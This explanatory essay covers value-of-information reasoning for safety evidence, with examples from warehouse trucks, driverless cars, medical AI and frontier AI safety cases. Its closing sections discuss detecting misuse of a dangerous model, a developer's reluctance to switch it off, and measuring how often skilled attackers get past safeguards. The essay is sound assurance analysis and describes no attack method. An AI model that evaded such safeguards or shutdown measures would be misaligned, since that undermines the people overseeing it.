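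This makes HSE's rule hard to apply to evidence. The benefit of a safety measure is proportional to the harm it prevents, so an employer can compare the margin in the result with the uncertainty in the inputs. The value of a test is not proportional in this way, so the developer has to repeat the calculation with the inputs at each end of their range.

The developer then has to choose which row to act on. HSE expects employers to use cautious inputs or justify the ones they use, which here means using the £6 million figure. On that figure, the developer should buy the test if the chance of a false claim is 10%. If the chance is 20%, which is above the upper limit of 16%, it should impose the speed limit without testing, so caution about harm does not always lead to gathering more evidence.

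A result becomes more uncertain when it depends on several uncertain inputs. If two estimates are multiplied and each could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of nine, though it is less likely that both are wrong by that much in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range with the same level of confidence is about 4.7 times either way (3 raised to the power √2). Interviewees told Sujan and colleagues that this build-up of errors can leave them with little confidence in the overall result.

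One of the two possible mistakes is often worse than the other, and this can settle a choice when the probabilities are too uncertain to do so. Suppose the harm is £2 million but the chance of a false claim could be anything from 3% to 30%. If the chance is 3%, buying the test raises the developer's expected loss by £33,750 compared with running the truck at full speed untested. If it is 30%, buying the test lowers the expected loss by £337,500. A developer who can't tell which figure is right has good reason to buy the test.

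The train operator LNER had a narrow result of this kind when it considered fitting better sanders, which drop sand on slippery rails to help the wheels grip. It was responding to a recommendation made after two passenger trains collided at Salisbury. ORR reports that LNER found two options grossly disproportionate and a third only potentially so. LNER planned further sensitivity analysis and used a review by specialist advisers to decide on the third option, rather than rejecting it on the calculated figure.

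HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that UK officials still put too much emphasis on benefit-cost ratios when they decide on public spending. The Treasury promised to make clear that its guidance does not endorse arbitrary thresholds, and that a project can be good value even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs. A safety developer has less freedom than a minister, because the law requires a reason for refusing a measure.

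### Using a computer to organise judgements

Break-even analysis works well for one test and one claim, but a large software project may have dozens of possible tests, reviews and analyses that support one another to different degrees. Twenty optional pieces of evidence can be combined in more than a million ways, too many for a committee to compare.

Standish built a tool for this problem in an engineering doctorate sponsored by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (*Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, 2020). Buyers of safety-critical software traditionally judge it by whether the developers followed a prescribed process. If buyers accept no other evidence, they may have to exclude a usable product. Standish wanted to let them combine different kinds of evidence.

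The tool's user records judgements about the characteristics of each piece of evidence and considers what it would cost and how long it would take. The tool handles the judgements with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a user might treat a set of tests as mostly "high" coverage but partly "medium". A genetic algorithm then searches for efficient combinations of evidence. Such algorithms start with many candidate combinations, keep those that score well, and mix and alter them to produce new ones.

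Standish tried the tool on several defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence can achieve a level of compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. This is useful to a ministry considering software with incomplete development records. It does not establish that the two approaches prevent accidents equally well. Establishing that would require following the systems in service.

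Any automatic search of this kind also tends to select evidence that the assessors have overrated, because it favours items that are cheap and highly rated. If they give too much credit to years of trouble-free service in a different aircraft, that service history is likely to appear in most of the recommended sets, because the records already exist and cost almost nothing. A developer can guard against this by asking an independent assessor to re-rate the few items that appear in nearly every set, without seeing the first scores.

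## Weighing further evidence for AI systems

The software in the metal press reads forty signals and behaves the same way after delivery as it did on the test rig. Its developer can say fairly precisely what a test covers and how long the result will hold. A learned system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, and its developer often knows neither. That makes further evidence harder to value, and some of it goes out of date before its benefits have covered its cost.

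### Settings that nobody can list

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a camera system that finds and reads road signs. One high-definition picture contains more than six million numbers, and the system works on open roads, so nobody can write out every input it might receive. It can also fail by missing a stop sign or confusing 30 with 60. Or it might read a sign correctly but misjudge where it applies, so that the car stops on a motorway for a sign meant for the exit.

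*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that gaps in knowledge are inevitable in an "open context", the engineering term for a setting that nobody can fully specify in advance. If engineers don't know everything a vehicle will meet, their requirements will be incomplete, and so will the tests based on them.

Developers can still divide the setting into combinations of conditions and look for gaps in their data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, do this for 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, which gives 16,856 combinations. A check might show that the developer has no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

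Filling every hole soon becomes too expensive. At 100 pictures per combination, the developer would need about 1.7 million, and adding five levels of dirt on the lens would raise that to 8.4 million. It makes more sense to rank the holes by the harm they could cause. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70, so the developer should first collect pictures of the signs that the system tends to read too high.

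A value-of-information calculation starts from a list of things that might be true, so it can only assess the value of investigating hazards that somebody has already identified. The developer therefore has to set aside part of the budget for finding new hazards, but can't calculate how large that part should be.

### What York's guidance requires

The University of York, where engineers devised the 2009 test for gaps in evidence, now publishes guidance for autonomous systems such as delivery robots and driverless cars. The July 2026 version of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) revised the stage in which developers show that the system meets its safety requirements. Developers must write a verification plan and explain why the planned work will provide enough evidence.

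For tests, the justification should address several questions about coverage:

- Does every safety requirement have tests?
- Do the tests cover enough features of the setting, and enough combinations of them?
- Do they cover the situations the system may get into?
- Do they include enough events that are unlikely but dangerous?

The developer must still decide what counts as "enough", as British defence contractors had to in 2007, because neither this stage nor the rest of SACE contains a test for when further evidence would cost too much. Hawkins and colleagues call justifying the level of coverage a major challenge and note that the field has no accepted standards for testing autonomous systems. They also leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" out of the guidance, because it depends on law, ethics and how much risk people will tolerate.

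AMLAS, which covers only the learned component, comes a little closer to a cost test. Hawkins and colleagues accept less than ideal data when money or practical limits prevent better, provided the developer gives a clear rationale. For example, nobody can reasonably collect pictures of small children running in front of fast cars. Developers may also use altered or simulated data where collecting real data would be too dangerous or "prohibitively expensive". The guidance does not specify what expense counts as prohibitive, or how to compare the expense with the benefit.

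AMLAS and the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) guidance for autonomous systems both scale some of the work to the risk. In AMLAS, the more critical a model is, the more independent its checkers should be of its developers. The SCSC guidance relates the choice of techniques to the level of criticality. This helps a developer choose a suitable method, but not decide when to stop using it.

A developer could fill the gap by adding the 2009 test to the SACE verification plan. Alongside the planned tests, the plan would list the best tests left out, with the price of each and what it would add. Because the plan comes before the results, the developer would have to justify leaving those tests out before knowing whether the system had passed.

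Restricting a system's use is often the cheapest alternative to gathering more evidence, but it is harder with an autonomous system, which has to detect when the restriction applies. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. If the rain turns to sleet and then gradually to snow, the robot may not detect that it should stop. Handing control to a person isn't always safe either, since a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. Similarly, the warehouse truck's speed limit protects people in dim aisles only if the truck can detect that an aisle is dim, and that ability also needs evidence.

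### Evidence that goes out of date

Developers often retrain learned systems on new data. Under AMLAS, they must repeat the deployment stage for every update, including the tests of the model inside the complete system. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) note in *I came, I saw, I certified* that developers must also show again that a system is safe when its setting changes, and that revising a safety case by hand adds to the work. One preliminary safety case they mention, for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces, was already 200 pages long.

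An update can therefore make a worthwhile test worth less than it costs. In the earlier truck example, a £60,000 test in a darkened hall was worth £122,500. Suppose the harm and the cost of the speed limit in that calculation are totals for five years of use, spread evenly. If the developer replaces the model after one year and the old result provides no information about the new model, the test informs only one of those five years and is worth £24,500. The result would have to stay valid for about two and a half years for the test to be worth its cost.

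On those figures, the developer should run the truck at full speed without testing it, which few assessors would accept. If harm to workers counts three times as much, the developer should impose the speed limit without testing. Frequent updates can therefore make restrictions a better choice than gathering more evidence.

But the first test may cost more than later ones, because the developer keeps the dummies and the written procedure. If a repeat cost only £15,000, five yearly tests would cost £120,000 and be worth £122,500, assuming each new model is as doubtful as the first. If the developer updated the model only once, halfway through, the two tests would cost £75,000 for the same benefit. Updating less often saves money on testing but delays any update that would make the truck safer.

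Tests can also lose their value when developers see them. In ordinary software, a programmer can repair a fault and run the failed test again, but a learned model may learn only the right answer to that one test. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a model may still fail in similar situations, so they want the final test data hidden from the developers. If the truck fails to detect a crouching dummy and the developer adds that picture to the training data, the next test needs different dummies in different places. The budget should include these new tests, since developers will often need them.

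### What driverless miles can show

Driverless cars are the best-known case of evidence that takes too long to gather. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, estimated how far they would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula for tests without a failure, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

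Fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. At the 2013 rate, one would expect about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a one in four chance of none, so even a record of no deaths could not show that the cars cause fewer deaths.

Evidence about less severe crashes builds up faster because they are more common. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than would be expected from human drivers in the same areas. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the result is still much stronger evidence than anyone had in 2016. It suggests that developers should look for an outcome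 common enough to count and closely related to the harm they want to prevent.

Injury crashes are an imperfect substitute for deaths, because a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still handle one rare situation disastrously. Loba and colleagues therefore want developers to meet two sets of limits, one for the fleet's overall record and one for particular situations, and to keep checking both after release. The overall record also combines miles driven by successive versions of the software, so millions of safe miles by earlier versions can hide a new fault in the latest one.

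### Whether waiting costs lives

Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that human drivers go on killing people while a developer of driverless cars gathers evidence. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they simulated, the earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over 30 years.

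Their argument is about how safe a car should be, and it assumes somebody knows the car is 10% safer. A developer who lacks evidence doesn't know that. Suppose human drivers would cause ten deaths a year over the miles a new driverless fleet would take over, and the fleet has an 80% chance of causing five a year and a 20% chance of causing twenty. The table compares four policies over ten years.

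| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Never release the cars | 100 |
| Release them now and never withdraw them | 80 |
| Test for a year, then release them only if they are safer | 64 |
| Release them now and withdraw them after a year if they are worse | 62 |

Waiting leads to two more deaths than the last policy, because people lose a year of probably safer cars, but sixteen fewer than releasing the cars and never withdrawing them. The case for an early release therefore depends heavily on whether the company would withdraw the cars after a bad year, when it had already spent money on the fleet and had customers relying on it. It also depends on the starting probability that the cars are worse. If that were above one in three, even the first year would cause more deaths than it prevented, on average.

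A company might try to reduce the danger by starting with a small fleet. With a hundredth of the cars, the expected number of deaths in the first year would be 0.05 if the cars are safer and 0.2 if they are worse. Most likely nobody would die in either case, so the company would learn almost nothing about the cars' death rate. It would have to judge them by more common events, such as minor crashes and emergency braking.

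Counting deaths also leaves out who dies. An early release may kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived, while the people it saves never find out that it saved them. Hawkins and colleagues note that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a similar one under human control. They cite a consultation in which the UK Law Commission asked whether driverless cars should be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Public reaction to a crash could also delay the technology for years, and some of the people an early release was supposed to save would then die.

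The argument works only if the system replaces something more dangerous. If the warehouse truck replaces a careful driver with a good record, a month's delay costs the warehouse money but probably causes no deaths.

### Testing where failures are likely

A fairly safe system passes nearly every random test, so each test provides little information. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a way to get more information from each test. The method has three steps, which engineers usually carry out in a simulator.

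Engineers first look for the conditions in which the system is likely to fail. They train a simple statistical model on the results so far, and it picks the next test near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then run many more tests in the dangerous region than would occur there by chance, along with some ordinary ones. Finally they correct for having chosen so many dangerous tests. Each result gets the weight

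chance of this situation in normal use ÷ chance of this situation in the tests

Suppose a car meets a dangerous kind of situation once in 10,000 drives and crashes in 10% of those situations. The crash rate is then 1 in 100,000 drives. Engineers would need about 2.5 million random simulated drives to estimate this rate with a standard error of 20% of its value.

Now suppose the engineers take half the test drives from the dangerous region. Each of those drives gets a weight of about 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1 in 5,000. One test drive in twenty ends in a crash, and 1/20 × 1/5,000 gives the same crash rate of 1 in 100,000. But because crashes are common in these tests, the engineers need only about 475 drives for the same precision.

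The saving is so large because the example assumes the car never crashes anywhere else. Only about 240 of the 475 drives test ordinary conditions. If the car also crashed once in every 1,000 ordinary drives, there would be a 79% chance that none of those 240 drives would end in a crash, and the true crash rate would be about a hundred times the estimate. Engineers who use the method still need a good reason to believe they have found all the dangerous regions.

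DNV reports tests of the method on a car's adaptive cruise control and on a drone that had to stay within a safe range of heights. In both, the method gave steadier estimates and tighter upper limits on the failure rate than random testing, though DNV doesn't say how many tests this saved. DNV also stresses that the result depends on how realistic the simulator is and whether the engineers have described normal use correctly.

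If a simulator made the truck's test much cheaper, the test would be worth buying over a wider range of probabilities in the earlier break-even analysis. However, Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often handle sensor noise such as reflections poorly, and this noise may be what confuses a truck in a dim aisle with a polished floor. The developer should spend some of the savings on real drives to check the simulator, especially near the conditions where the simulated truck began to fail.

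### Which patients to test

A model's average performance is a poor guide to where more evidence is needed. For example, in AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues discuss a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. It appeared highly accurate, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a similar model for 5,000 men and 5,000 women a year. Having a doctor check every result would cost £50,000 a year for each group. If the model is unreliable for a group and nobody checks its results, the expected harm is £400,000. The hospital estimates that the chance of the model being unreliable is 1% for men and, because there are so few women in the data, 20% for women.

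For men, relying on the model has an expected loss of £4,000, far less than the cost of the checks. Finding out for certain whether the model is reliable would be worth only £3,500 a year. For women, the expected loss is £80,000, so without more evidence the hospital should have a doctor check every result. Finding out for certain would be worth £40,000 a year, because there is an 80% chance that the model is reliable and the hospital could drop the checks.

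The hospital should therefore pay for more evidence about women. Another 1,000 records from the original source would make the test look much larger but add only about 64 women.

A hospital can also gather evidence while clinicians still make the decisions. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system for diagnosing eye disease advises clinicians for six months, and they can override it. This adds little risk for patients, and the main drawback for the hospital is a longer wait for any savings. But clinicians may come to trust the advice too much, which would make the system look more accurate than it is. The hospital can reduce this problem by recording each clinician's diagnosis before showing the system's.

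More test cases may also be less useful than better answers to the existing ones, because a larger test gives a more precise result but doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which the measured errors of an eye-disease model fell by 30% when three specialists decided the correct diagnoses by discussion instead of majority vote.

### Confidence in general-purpose models

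Large language models have an even wider range of uses than driverless cars, and some of their users are trying to do harm. AMLAS was not written for these models. Paterson and colleagues explain that they are concerned with traditional learned components, such as image classifiers. Car and aircraft makers can use established standards to decide how much safety work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers of the most advanced AI models have no such standard and must decide for themselves.

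Barrett and colleagues studied a safety case for the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, because it would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and poses no risk of new kinds of attack. They took a small part of the case, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident that all seven held, they needed 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

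With fifty such components, each would need 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such levels when a component depends on predicting future events. They suggest that several independent arguments for the same claim might help. A developer could also make a weaker claim, for example that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage. Confidence in that claim would be easier to reach, but whoever approves the release would have to accept the stated risk.

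Somebody has to supply a probability for each component. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues replace the human experts with language models. They argue that others can repeat this process and that it could be more transparent than asking human experts.

A panel like this costs little to run, so a developer can rerun it whenever the evidence changes. But getting the same answer again doesn't make it right. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, in which case agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions. The developer could test the panel on questions with known answers, but good results would be less reassuring for new kinds of cyberattack, which have no track record.

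A safety case may also depend on how quickly the developer would react if the model turned out to be dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer would detect misuse in time and a 40% chance that it would then switch the system off, which gives a 20% chance overall. Even if the developer were certain to detect misuse in time, the overall chance would rise only to 40%, because better evidence about detection wouldn't make the developer less reluctant to switch off its product. A rule that automatically suspends the dangerous function, tested with a drill, would probably achieve more than another study of detection.

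Barrett and colleagues also propose that developers prioritise doubts by how much each could reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it could break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve. These factors are close to what a value-of-information calculation needs, but the developer should also consider whether resolving the doubt could change the decision to release the model. For systems that can do little harm, Barrett and colleagues think that measuring confidence could help a developer see when to stop gathering evidence. For the most dangerous systems, they expect that developers may always need to make the greatest possible effort.

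### The price of testing a general-purpose model

Automated tests can be fairly cheap to run. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 trials of AI agents, using nine models and nine sets of tasks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a trial. The trials tested ability in areas such as coding and customer service. Safety tests can cost much more if they need specialists to attack the model or volunteers to attempt a dangerous task with its help.

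Delay may cost more than the tests themselves. If a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a week and a further study would take three weeks, it might put the cost of delay at $30 million. Unlike the oil company in HSE's example, the developer may lose some of that income for good, because customers may go to a rival and the model will soon be obsolete. But it should count only the income it would really lose, and not the whole three weeks if the study can run while engineers finish other work.

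Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model required them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give people enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to require those safeguards. It needed more detailed study to be sure.

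This is the same choice as imposing the truck's speed limit without paying for the test. It makes sense if the safeguards are less of a burden than the delay and work well enough even if the model is dangerous. The most useful further evidence would then be about the safeguards, such as how often a skilled attacker can get past them. Finding out exactly how dangerous the model is would matter less, unless it might prove too dangerous for even the stricter safeguards.
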